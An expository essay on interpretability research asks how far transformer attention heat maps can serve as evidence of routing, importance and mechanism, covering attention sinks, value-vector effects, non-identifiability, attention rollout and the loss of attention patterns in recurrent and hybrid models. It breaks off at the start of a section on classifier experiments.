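# How reliable transformer attention patterns have been as evidence, and what is lost when recurrent models replace attention

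## Attention patterns, and what recurrent models have in their place

Transformers, the kind of neural network behind most large language models, process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a transformer computes a set of weights over the tokens up to that point. These weights determine how much information flows from each earlier position into the current one. They are easy to extract and draw as a heat map, and researchers have long read them as evidence of what a model is doing. For nearly as long, other researchers have objected that people draw conclusions from the heat maps that the maps can't support.

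The dispute now matters in practice because many newer models replace most of their attention layers with recurrent layers, which carry a running summary of the text and produce no attention weights. How much evidence is lost depends on how good the weights were as evidence, which depends on what they are.

### How one attention head works

In a transformer, each token position has its own long vector of numbers, called the *residual stream*. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads from it and adds its result back, so partway through the network, the vector at a position is the sum of the token's embedding and everything earlier layers added, which can include information about other tokens.

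A transformer's multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately, while its attention layers move information between positions. Each attention layer has several *attention heads* that run in parallel, and its output is the sum of their outputs.

Write xᵢ for the residual vector at position i. A head has four learned matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, and uses three of them to compute a query, a key and a value at each position:

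qᵢ = xᵢ W_Q,  kᵢ = xᵢ W_K,  vᵢ = xᵢ W_V

At position i, the head takes the dot product of the query qᵢ with the key kⱼ of every position j up to and including i, and divides by √d, where d is the length of the key vector. This gives a score sᵢⱼ for each position. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ)

The weights are positive and sum to 1, so a position's weight can fall merely because another position's score rose. Scores of 4, 1 and 1, for instance, become weights of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. Each aᵢⱼ is an *attention weight*. A head's *attention pattern* on a text is the full table of these weights, with a row for each reading position and a column for each position read.

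The head then mixes the value vectors in those proportions and passes the mixture through its last matrix:

oᵢ = (Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ) W_O

The layer adds oᵢ to the residual stream at position i, and the head's work there is done.

Elhage and colleagues noticed that the four matrices only ever act in pairs. The product W_Q W_Kᵀ, which they call the *QK circuit*, determines which tokens the head attends to. The product W_V W_O, the *OV circuit*, determines what the head writes when it attends to them. These are separate functions, and the attention pattern is the output of the QK circuit alone. In one of their examples, a head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", which helps the model predict "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The OV circuit receives only "keep", so it has to make "mind" and "bay" more likely together. This also makes the model slightly more likely to produce "keep … in bay",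 a side effect that the attention pattern doesn't reveal.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes running a model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns fixed. In a model made only of attention layers, the final scores for the next token are then a linear function of the input tokens, which makes them far easier to analyse. Because this method takes the patterns as given, it can't explain why the heads attended to the tokens they did.

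### What a pattern can be evidence for

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". *Induction heads* produce completions like this. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and predicts that token again. Here it attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", and its OV circuit copies the name into the prediction.

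Suppose a heat map shows a weight of 0.9 from the second "Aunt" to "Sally". A reader might draw three claims from it, each going further than the last. A *routing claim* is that this head read from the position of "Sally". An *importance claim* is that the model's output depended on the token at that position. A *mechanism claim* is about what the head does and why it attended there, for example that it searches for whatever followed the current word last time and copies it.

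The routing claim holds almost by definition, because the weight is the number that multiplies the value vector of "Sally" in the sum. It needs two small qualifications. A large weight on a tiny value vector adds very little to the sum, and Elhage and colleagues observed heads that attend to such a position when nothing matches. Also, the head reads the residual vector at the position of "Sally", which by then contains more than the word itself.

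A high attention weight doesn't show that the attention matters to the model's output, because the outputs of many heads are added together and another head may supply the same information by another path. To change the model's answer on the "Aunt Sally" text, Kamath and colleagues had to interfere with roughly 3–10% of all heads. They guessed that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer starts to. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to manipulate fewer than half as many, which fits that guess.

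It is even harder to infer a mechanism from attention weights. Each weight comes from comparing a query with a key, but it doesn't show what made them match. In the simplest induction circuit, a head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it, and so records at "Sally" that the preceding token was "Aunt". The induction head's query at the second "Aunt" matches that record. The earlier head's heat map shows only that it attends one token back, and Elhage and colleagues warn that anyone who missed the connection between the two heads would "totally misunderstand" what the earlier one is for.

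The mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku was fuzzier than the simple circuit. Kamath and colleagues split the attention scores into contributions from pairs of *features*, which are directions in the model's activations that represent nameable things. The heads attending to "Sally" seemed to match both names in general and names of aunts or uncles in particular. The earlier heads, attending from "Sally" to the first "Aunt", matched first names with titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", though the analysis left out the effects of position, which may also matter. On this text, "look one token back" and "from a first name, look for a title" put the weight in the same place, so the attention pattern can't show which rule the heads follow. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from what the heads could match at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and gave generic aunt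 names instead.

Elhage and colleagues (2021) and Kamath and colleagues (2025) judge attention patterns differently mostly because they wanted to explain different things. Elhage and colleagues called an induction head's own pattern very informative because it showed routing well. For a fair number of tokens, they could explain the model's behaviour by saying that the head attended to an earlier token and predicted its return. Kamath and colleagues wanted the mechanism, so they did not find "the model attended to 'Sally'" a useful explanation, since it leaves out why the model attended there and not elsewhere.

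### Testing what a pattern suggests

Researchers call an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it matches how the model reached its output. "It answered Sally because it looked at Sally" is very plausible. Testing whether it is faithful usually requires an intervention, in which the experimenter changes something inside the model and observes the output.

Researchers in this literature often use two interventions. In an *ablation*, they remove a component, or replace its output with an uninformative one, to test whether the model needs it. In *activation patching*, they copy an internal value, such as a component's output, from a run on one prompt into a run on another, to test whether it is enough to steer the answer. The two methods can give quite different results for the same part of a model.

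In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with only a few attention layers, a dictionary of eight entries such as "mango=wood" and asked for the value of one key. One attention layer placed 0.83 of its attention on the correct entry. When they ablated the block of three layers just before it, that attention fell to 0.06, but accuracy stayed at 1.00. Later attention layers had retrieved the answer, so the model didn't need the first lookup to answer correctly. The lookup still contributed, because the ablation cut the model's margin in favour of the correct value over an alternative by about half.

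Patching the same block gave the opposite result. Zeng and colleagues copied the block's output at the final position from a prompt about one key into a prompt about another. In 99 of 100 pairs, the model answered the first prompt's question, and the attention moved to the first prompt's entry.

We can use interventions to grade attention patterns as evidence. A pattern was *decisive* if it led researchers to a conclusion that interventions then confirmed and that would have been hard to reach without it. It was *misleading* if an intervention contradicted its natural reading. Many published patterns are neither because nobody followed them up, so they are weak evidence for or against the reliability of attention patterns.

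The "hard to reach without it" part of the definition of "decisive" is difficult to test, because nobody can repeat a past discovery without the heat maps. The closest substitute is to see how far researchers got with models that have no heat maps.

### What a recurrent layer computes

Attention is expensive because every token's query meets every earlier key, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A recurrent layer avoids the comparisons. It keeps a fixed-size memory, the *recurrent state* h, and at each token t it does two things:

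hₜ = Aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ

yₜ = Cₜ hₜ

Aₜ controls how much of the old state the layer keeps, Bₜ controls what it adds from the current token, and Cₜ controls what it reads out as the output yₜ. In recent designs, the layer computes these coefficients from the current token. Once they are fixed, the update is linear in the state. Layers of this form include *state-space models*, of which Mamba is the best known.

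In these equations, the layer processes token t using only the current input and the previous state. It doesn't go back to earlier tokens or compute a separate number for each one, so there is no table of weights over them. A toy example shows how completely tokens can merge in the state. Suppose the state is a single number that starts at zero, with A = 0.5 and B = C = 1. The inputs 4 and then 2 leave a state of 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4, and the inputs 0 and then 4 also leave a state of 4. The state alone therefore doesn't show how much each input contributed.

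Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Attention Architectures*, derive one family of recurrent layers from attention itself, and the derivation shows the exact step at which the weights drop out. Replace the exponential of the query–key product with a product φ(qᵢ)·φ(kⱼ), where φ is some fixed transformation of each vector, and leave out the normalisation. The head's weighted sum can then be regrouped:

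Σⱼ (φ(qᵢ)·φ(kⱼ)) vⱼ = (Σⱼ vⱼ ⊗ φ(kⱼ)) φ(qᵢ)

(The symbol ⊗ is the outer product, a grid of every entry of one vector times every entry of the other.) The left side has one number for each earlier token, much as in ordinary attention. The right side has one matrix, to which each token adds its contribution in turn. Multiplying that matrix once by the current query gives the same output as the left side. A model that runs the right-hand side never computes the numbers on the left, although researchers can reconstruct something like them afterwards, called *implicit attention*.

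Plain addition has a cost, as Cerruti and colleagues explain. The more pairs of keys and values go into a matrix of fixed size, the more they interfere, and a query for one value picks up bits of others. Newer layers manage the memory more carefully. Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Qwen3.5, first shrinks the old memory S by a factor α, then checks what that memory already returns for the current key, and writes only the correction:

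Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ (vₜ − αₜ Sₜ₋₁ kₜ) ⊗ kₜ

Here kₜ is the key after its transformation, and βₜ sets the write strength. Every term is either linear in the old memory or independent of it, so the update still fits the pair of equations above, with a more complicated A. Kimi Delta Attention, from Moonshot AI, refines this by giving each channel of the key its own rate of forgetting.

Many authors call these recurrent layers "linear attention", and one type is named Kimi Delta Attention, but they don't produce attention weights in the sense used above. The difference shows in what each kind of layer stores. In Kimi Linear, an earlier Moonshot model, an attention layer stores a vector of 576 numbers for every token, whereas a recurrent layer stores only a fixed-size state and a short window of recent inputs, according to *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026).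 Based on the head sizes that Qwen, Alibaba's model team, lists for Qwen3.5-9B, each recurrent head's state holds 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, however long the text is.

Ablation and patching still work on recurrent layers, which read from a residual stream and add to it just as attention layers do. Zeng and colleagues even redirected a model's answer by copying the recurrent state from one prompt to another. But researchers lack the attention heat map that would have suggested where to intervene.

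### Hybrid models

Purely recurrent models tend to be poor at copying and at recalling exact details from earlier in the text, a weakness that researchers commonly put down to the compression of everything into a fixed-size state. A small number of attention layers repairs much of the damage. A *hybrid model* is a language model that combines recurrent computation with a smaller amount of ordinary attention, and Zeng and colleagues list Nemotron-H, Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H among the released models built this way. For some current hybrids, the developers' model cards and Zeng and colleagues give the number of layers of each kind:

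| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Type of recurrent layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24 | 8 | Gated DeltaNet |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48 | 16 | Gated DeltaNet |
| Granite-4.0-H (1B and 7B) | 36 | 4 | Mamba-2 |
| Kimi K3 | 69 | 24 | Kimi Delta Attention |

The figures for Kimi K3 come from Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes that model as essentially Kimi Linear scaled up from 48 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion, so the design is no longer confined to small or experimental systems. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the proprietary frontier by 93 days on December 3, 2026, by the reckoning of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

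In these models, roughly three quarters to nine tenths of the layers that move information between tokens have no attention pattern, and the patterns in the remaining layers are starting to cover fewer tokens. Kimi K3.1 Pro replaces some of K3's full attention layers with sparse ones, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026). A sparse attention layer still computes weights, but only over a selection of the earlier tokens.

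## Mathematical analysis: what attention weights leave out

Several steps of a transformer's calculation can create a mismatch between a token's attention weight and its effect on the output. The arithmetic shows how large this mismatch can be, and measurements on trained models show its actual size.

### The size and direction of value vectors

The output matrix W_O is linear, so applying it to each value vector before the sum gives the same result as applying it afterwards. Write ṽⱼ = vⱼ W_O for the projected value vector at position j. The head's output is then

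oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ ṽⱼ

Position j adds the vector aᵢⱼ ṽⱼ, but a heat map shows only the weight aᵢⱼ. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring the vector's length, ‖aᵢⱼ ṽⱼ‖. For example, a weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.08, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 adds one of length 0.5.

They applied this measure to BERT, an early Google language model in which tokens attend in both directions, using 992 pairs of paragraphs from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had found that BERT's heads give very large weights to punctuation and to the separator token that marks the end of a paragraph. These tokens contributed little when measured by vector length. The separator's weight and the length of its value vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors. The correlation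 for ordinary words was only −0.06.

Kobayashi and colleagues also checked the measure against known answers. They trained a German-to-English translation model and tried to match each English word to its German counterpart by picking the German word with either the largest weight or the longest weighted vector. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using weights and 25.0% using vector lengths, averaged over five training runs. An existing alignment program had an error rate of 28.4%. Choosing the right layer reduced errors far more than using lengths instead of weights, since the average layer had an error rate of 68.5% with weights and 60.4% with lengths.

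Length still doesn't show whether a vector moves the output or gets cancelled by the others. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure how far each weighted vector points along the output:

cᵢⱼ = ⟨oᵢ, aᵢⱼ ṽⱼ⟩ / ‖oᵢ‖² = aᵢⱼ × (‖ṽⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) × cos(oᵢ, ṽⱼ)

A token's contribution weight is the product of its attention weight, the length of its value vector relative to that of the output vector, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Like attention weights, contribution weights sum to 1 across positions, but one is negative when the token's value vector points away from the output.

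Here is a small case with three tokens and two-dimensional vectors:

| Token | Attention weight | Projected value vector | Weighted vector | Length of weighted vector | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | (6, 0) | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | (6, −8) | (0.6, −0.8) | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The output is the sum of the weighted vectors, (1.2, 0). Token A has eight times the attention of B and a longer weighted vector, yet B accounts for half of the output and A for none of it. Removing A would still change the output to (1.2, −0.8), because A's vector cancels the downward part of C's. A contribution weight measures a token's share of the sum the head produced, which can differ from the effect of removing that token.

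Cunningham and Muça Cirone ran that second kind of test as well. They ranked the tokens in each head of Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B by four measures:

- the attention weight
- the weight times the length of the value vector
- that product divided by the length of the layer's output
- the absolute contribution weight, computed against the combined output of all the layer's heads

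They then set the value vectors of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens to zero, layer by layer, and recorded how much worse the model predicted the text. If a measure is good, removing the top tokens should make predictions much worse, and removing the bottom ones should change them very little. On school mathematics problems, contribution weights did best on both tests for every model and every removal rate, and raw attention weights did worst. Adding direction to the measure helped more than adding length. Results on educational web text were similar, except that the same ranking of measures took longer to emerge when top-ranked tokens were removed from DeepSeek-7B.

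One rule had a large effect on this result. The researchers protected attention sinks from removal because they wanted to measure the importance of meaningful tokens. When they allowed sinks to be removed, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse at once, while removing those with the highest contribution weights did more gradual damage. They count the collapse against attention weights, even though their test rates a measure as better when removing its top-ranked tokens does more damage. Excluding sinks is sensible for finding out which words mattered, but it means the test doesn't show that raw attention is worst at finding the tokens the model can't do without.

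The same tokens also affect how well a heat map approximates contribution. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, attention weights explained about 5% of the variance in contribution weights across all tokens. Leaving out the first token raised that to 45%, so a heat map is a moderate guide to contribution if its first column is ignored. Multiplying the attention weight by the cosine raised the figure to 83%.

### Attention sinks

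BERT's separator is an early example of an *attention sink*, a token that receives a large share of attention while contributing little content. In models that process text from left to right, the sink is usually the first token. According to *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), Xiao and colleagues identified sinks in large language models in 2023 and traced them to the softmax. The weights must sum to 1, so a head must assign all of its attention even when its query matches nothing. The first token can receive this attention because every later position can attend to it.

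Cunningham and Muça Cirone report that the first token received 71% of the attention in LLaMA-3.1-8B, averaged over heads and layers, but made only 14% of the contribution. They give identical figures for the 3-billion-parameter model, so one of the two entries may be a copying error. In the smallest model they measured, with 1 billion parameters, the first token received 63% of the attention and made 24% of the contribution.

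Sinks can distort summary statistics as well as heat maps. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, averaged attention by distance to see how quickly it fades. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the average weight on a token 95 positions back was about 13% of the weight on a token 5 positions back. At 100 positions back, it was 367%. Their sampling had made the position 100 tokens back coincide with the start of the text, where the sink is, so they dropped that distance from the analysis. The error would have been much harder to notice if the overlap had been spread over many distances.

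#### Sinks as an off switch

The usual explanation is that a head attends to a sink in order to do nothing. Clark and colleagues proposed this for BERT's separator in 2019, and the short value vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found there fit the proposal. The vectors have to be short for the trick to work. Suppose the sink gets a weight of 1 − ε, no other value vector is longer than V, and the head's output must be no longer than δ. Then

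‖ṽ_sink‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

With 0.95 of the attention on the sink, V = 1 and δ = 0.01, the sink's value vector can be no longer than about 0.063. A lemma in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) states that if the sink takes all the attention and the output must be exactly zero, the sink's value vector must be zero. The paper also describes a single attention head trained on a task that required it to suppress its output under certain conditions. In principle, the head could have spread its attention over values that cancel, but it learned a sink in every run tested.

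*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) makes the stronger claim that on some tasks of this conditional kind, a softmax transformer must form sinks. The link to the softmax suggests adding a constant to its denominator, a remedy that *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) credits to Miller (2023). If three tokens all score −5, the ordinary softmax still gives each a weight of 1/3. With 1 added to the denominator, each gets about 0.007, so the head can output almost nothing without a sink.

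*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes the off-switch theory as valuable because it connects the high weights, short value vectors and unusually large activations seen at sinks. But according to the survey, nobody has explained what makes the value vectors shrink during training, or how the growing weights and shrinking vectors reinforce each other.

#### Whether sinks also suppress information

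Cunningham and Muça Cirone conclude that sinks actively suppress information. When they scaled the sink's short value vector down towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of LLaMA-3.1-8B, the model's predictions grew steadily worse. Removing the vector should have had little effect if the sink were purely an off switch. The vector pointed slightly away from those of other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2, while the others pointed slightly towards each other, at about +0.2. Many small weights on ordinary tokens would therefore add up to a drift in one shared direction, which the sink's vector would counteract.

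They model the length of a head's output as a function of the sink's weight α:

‖o‖ ≈ √(α²‖ṽ_sink‖² + 2α(1 − α)γ + (1 − α)²κ²)

Here κ is the length of the average vector from the other tokens, and γ is its dot product with the sink's vector. Suppose κ = 1, the sink's vector has length 0.3, and the cosine between the two vectors is −0.2, so that γ = −0.06. The output is then shortest, at 0.27, when α is about 0.88. At α = 1 its length rises to 0.3, because the other tokens no longer contribute anything for the sink's vector to cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found the same kind of curve in the model, with the shortest outputs at sink weights well below 1, and regard it as evidence against a simple shut-off.

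The curve alone is weak evidence for suppression. Even if the sink's vector were orthogonal to the others (γ = 0), the curve's minimum would be about 0.92, which is still below 1. The scaling experiment is better evidence because it shows that the model uses the vector. But the experiment shrinks the whole vector, including the part that doesn't oppose the other tokens, and later layers may just rely on a constant that the sink supplies. Removing only the opposing part would distinguish between these two explanations.

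Both sides accept that a large weight on the first token is almost no evidence of what that token means, and that the token can still be indispensable. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* recounts that removing it can badly damage a model trained to rely on it, even though many heads that specialise in attending to it look redundant. Diffusion language models, which generate text by refining all positions over several passes, depend on their sinks much less. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* describes work in which the sinks moved between passes and masking the largest ones caused only minor losses.

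### When different weights give the same output

Suppose a head's value vectors are single numbers, and three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The rest of the model receives the same number either way, so its prediction can't depend on which set of weights the head used.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, showed that this is the normal situation for long texts. Let T be the matrix whose rows are the projected value vectors, so that one row a of the attention pattern produces the output aT. A change ã to the weights leaves the output alone if

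ãT = 0 and Σⱼ ãⱼ = 0

In the example, ã is (0.2, −0.4, 0.2). A head's value vectors have a fixed length d_v, which is 64 in BERT, so T can have at most 64 independent rows however long the text is. Once the text has more than d_v + 1 tokens, some nonzero ã must satisfy both conditions. The altered weights must also be positive. Softmax weights are always positive, so they stay positive if ã is scaled down enough. With 1,000 tokens and value vectors of length 64, the weights can change in at least 935 independent directions without affecting the output. Brunner and colleagues call such weights *non-identifiable*, meaning that the head's output does not determine them.

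Their remedy, *effective attention*, subtracts the part of the weights that T sends to zero. In the example, both sets of weights become (0, 0.2, 0.4). Brunner and colleagues observed that this correction removed the peak of attention on BERT's separator in the middle layers. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (Sun and Marasović, 2021) tested it more widely, on BERT models trained for five language-understanding tasks. On a textual entailment task, the share of attention patterns dominated by vertical stripes, which mostly reflect attention to separators, fell from 27.9% to 11.5%. The separator was no longer prominent on four of the five tasks, and punctuation also received less attention.

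BERT's classification token kept its weight under effective attention, although Kobayashi and colleagues had found that its value vectors contributed little. The two corrections disagree because effective attention removes only the part of the attention weights whose contributions cancel exactly, so a token with a short but linearly independent value vector can keep a large effective weight.

Effective weights can be negative and needn't sum to 1, which makes them hard to interpret. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) proposed *efficient attention*, a version that does sum to 1, and argued that it is never negative. That argument fails when the values are 0, 1 and 2 and the weights are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, because the paper's projection then gives approximately 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. For the two sets of weights at the start of this section, the projection gives one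 third to every token. This removes the ambiguity, but it also hides the fact that one head favoured the middle token and the other avoided it. Both corrections describe the output better than they describe how the head weighted the tokens.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) objected in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that Brunner and colleagues had not asked whether a head could produce the alternative weights that would give the same output. A head computes its scores from queries and keys of length d_k, so its table of scores has a rank of at most d_k, meaning that at most d_k rows are independent and the rest are mixtures of those. For film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed 1,000 alternative attention patterns per review that gave the same output as the original. Every alternative needed a table of full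 rank, which a head with keys of length 64 could not have produced. The range of realistic alternatives is therefore much smaller than Brunner's count suggests, although this doesn't prove the real weights unique, and Bhardwaj and colleagues still consider them prone to ambiguity.

They also built transformers with less ambiguous weights, either by shortening the keys or by lengthening the value vectors to 512. On ten text-classification datasets, accuracy didn't fall. On the film reviews, the ordinary model reached 80.3% with keys of length 64 and 88.4% with keys of length 1, while the version with long value vectors reached 87.7%. These tasks need so little from attention that the results can't show whether a large language model would stay as accurate after the same change.

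A similar ambiguity arises between heads. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) proves that the sum of the heads' outputs isn't enough to determine what each head contributed.

Non-identifiability matters less for most uses of heat maps than its name suggests. Researchers record the weights as the model runs rather than inferring them from the output, and the model computes exactly one set for a given text. But the proof does rule out the assumption that different weights would have meant a different answer. The classifier experiments test this assumption by swapping one attention distribution for another.

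### Mixing across layers

After the first layer, the vector at each position contains information from other words, although a heat map still labels it with the original word. Brunner and colleagues estimated how much of each vector in BERT still came from the word at its position. They measured how sensitive the vector was to small changes in each input word, then calculated the share belonging to the word at that position. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. In the last two layers, another word had the largest share at about 30% of positions.

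The original word could usually still be recovered. After a learned linear transformation, the nearest word in the same sentence was the correct one for 93% of positions in the last layer. This is an easier test than picking the word from the whole vocabulary, but it shows that labeling a position with its original word is usually still accurate, even though the label is a poor summary of what else the position holds.

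*Attention rollout* tries to trace attention back to the input words. Abnar and Zuidema introduced it, along with *attention flow*, in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). Rollout averages the heads in each layer and mixes the result equally with the identity matrix I, which stands for the information that stays in place in the residual stream. It then multiplies the layers together:

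Â = ½A + ½I

R = Â_L × … × Â₂ × Â₁

In an example with two layers and three tokens, position 2 attends only to position 1 in layer 1, while positions 1 and 3 attend to themselves. In layer 2, position 3 attends only to position 2. From the layer 2 heat map, position 3 appears to draw only on token 2. Rollout attributes a quarter of position 3 to token 1, a quarter to token 2 and half to token 3, because half of what position 3 read at position 2 had come from token 1.

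Attention flow treats the same adjusted weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from each input token to the final position. In the example, the two pipes on the path between token 1 and position 3 each have a capacity of 0.5. Rollout multiplies these to get 0.25, whereas the maximum flow is 0.5. The flow from each of the other two tokens is also 0.5. This fits Abnar and Zuidema's observation that flow spreads importance over the most attended tokens, while rollout is more focused. Both methods agreed better than raw attention did with two other estimates of a word's importance, one from blanking the word out and one from gradients.

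Rollout corrects for mixing by making further assumptions. It treats every head as equally important, fixes the residual stream's share at one half, and leaves out value vectors and MLP layers, so an attention sink with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector near zero keeps its full influence. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) describes the central assumption as token identities combining linearly according to the attention weights. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats "influence" as a property of the rollout calculation, not as the exact evolution of the model's hidden states.

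Rollout maps also don't depend on the model's prediction. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that an image classifier's rollout map is the same whichever class scores highest, so a picture of a cat and a dog would get the same map for either answer.

*AtMan* (2023) compares rollout with a method that involves suppressing attention to parts of the input and observing how the output changes. On a question-answering dataset, rollout's average precision at locating the relevant text was 23.1, against 73.7 for the suppression method. The comparison puts rollout at a disadvantage, because Abnar and Zuidema designed it for models that classify text, and *AtMan* had to adapt it to a model that generates text. *AtMan* didn't test attention flow, because it required too much computation for large language models.

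### Near-arbitrary patterns in models that solve the task

The arguments so far concern the effect of a given weight. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether an attention pattern has to reflect the structure of the task. They studied this using bounded Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of several types, up to a fixed depth. For example, "[()]" is valid but "([)]" isn't. To predict which closing bracket can come next, a program would normally keep a stack of open brackets and check the top one. Intuitively, then, an attention head should attend to the last unmatched open bracket, and earlier researchers had reported such patterns.

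Wen and colleagues analysed transformers with two layers, assuming that the first layer tells the second only the type and depth of each bracket. Write s(r, x) for the attention score when a closing bracket r reads another bracket x. Under some further technical conditions, they proved that a model can predict optimally at every length only if, for every matching pair and any two closing brackets r and r′,

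s(r, open) − s(r, close) = s(r′, open) − s(r′, close)

Wen and colleagues call this the *balance condition*. To prove it, they insert matched pairs such as "()" into a text. A matched pair doesn't affect which bracket must close next, so its two contributions should cancel. If they left any remainder, enough inserted pairs would drown out the information about the unmatched brackets. For example, if the open bracket's value is +1 and the closing bracket's is −3, the head must give the open bracket exactly three times the closing bracket's weight, whichever closing bracket is the query. They also proved that, conversely, any scores that satisfy the condition can be part of a model that predicts optimally, given suitable first-layer vectors and a large enough MLP.

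The condition fixes the ratio within each matched pair but not how a head divides its attention among unmatched brackets, so very different patterns satisfy it. Uniform attention does too, because every difference in scores is then zero. A model with uniform attention can work by giving matching brackets opposite values, so that the pairs cancel and what remains encodes the type and depth of each unmatched bracket. The MLP then finds the deepest one. The heat map shows no structure because the stack is in the value vectors and the MLP. Models that Wen and colleagues trained with attention fixed to be uniform reached over 99% accuracy.

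A model that could use such a pattern might still not learn one, so they also trained ordinary small transformers, with two layers and one head, on brackets of two types nested up to four deep. All the models predicted the final closing bracket with at least 97% accuracy on texts like those in training. Most of their attention patterns didn't look like a stack, and the patterns changed with the random initialization. On one test string, the average squared difference between the patterns of two trained models was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for patterns drawn at random.

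When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer to supply each bracket's type and depth in a particular form, the average difference fell to 0.24, so trained models don't always show the variation that the theorem allows. The ordinary models also did far worse on texts of 400 to 500 brackets, so they hadn't learned the exact rule that the theorem describes. Penalizing violations of the balance condition during training improved their results on long texts. The researchers don't extend their conclusion to circuit studies, which follow the connections between components instead of reading one component alone.

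They also proved that interpreting a single weight matrix is no safer than interpreting a single attention pattern. By deleting different parts of a large enough random transformer, researchers could produce two models that do different things even though one chosen weight matrix is identical in both.

### Which claims the arguments damage

Attention weights leave out the size and direction of the value vectors, which weakens the claim that a token's weight measures its importance. A token with a large weight may add little to the output, or add something that another token cancels. Researchers can largely correct for this within a layer, because the value vectors are as easy to record as the weights.

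Attention sinks weaken the claim that attention weights show which tokens matter. The content of the first token rarely matters, but removing the token can severely degrade the model's output. Sinks also weaken the claim that attention patterns show what a head does, since a head that appears to select the first token may be inactive.

Non-identifiability undermines the importance claim only if that claim means that different weights would have changed the answer. Mixing across layers is the only argument here that undermines the routing claim. The head did read from the position, but the heat map labels that position with a single word, even though mixing has added information from other words. Any claim about that word's importance contains the same error.

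The Dyck results weaken the claim that attention patterns reveal how a model works. A model can follow the rules of a task without showing them in its attention pattern, so a pattern that looks meaningless doesn't show that the model lacks the rule. One head's pattern also can't establish which method a model uses, because the relevant computation may happen in the value vectors or the MLP.

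## The classifier experiments: do attention weights explain predictions?

Much of the evidence against attention weights as explanations comes from experiments on text classifiers in 2019 and 2020. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, concluded that the weights largely fail to explain predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to their testing method. The dispute was about importance claims, that is, whether a prediction depended on the words that received high weights.

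Few of the models were transformers. Most used a *BiLSTM*, a recurrent network that reads the text once forwards and once backwards. It produces a vector hₜ for each word, which can contain information from the whole text. A single attention layer on top gives each word one weight and mixes the vectors, and a final layer turns the mixture into a prediction:

uₜ = v · tanh(W₁hₜ + W₂q)

α = softmax(u)

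ŷ = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜhₜ)

The vector q represents a second text, such as a question, and is omitted if there is only one text. The function σ turns the final score into a probability. In a two-class task, the score that a word's vector would get on its own is sₜ = θ · hₜ. The prediction is σ(Σₜ αₜsₜ), so it depends on the attention weights only through the weighted average of these scores.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

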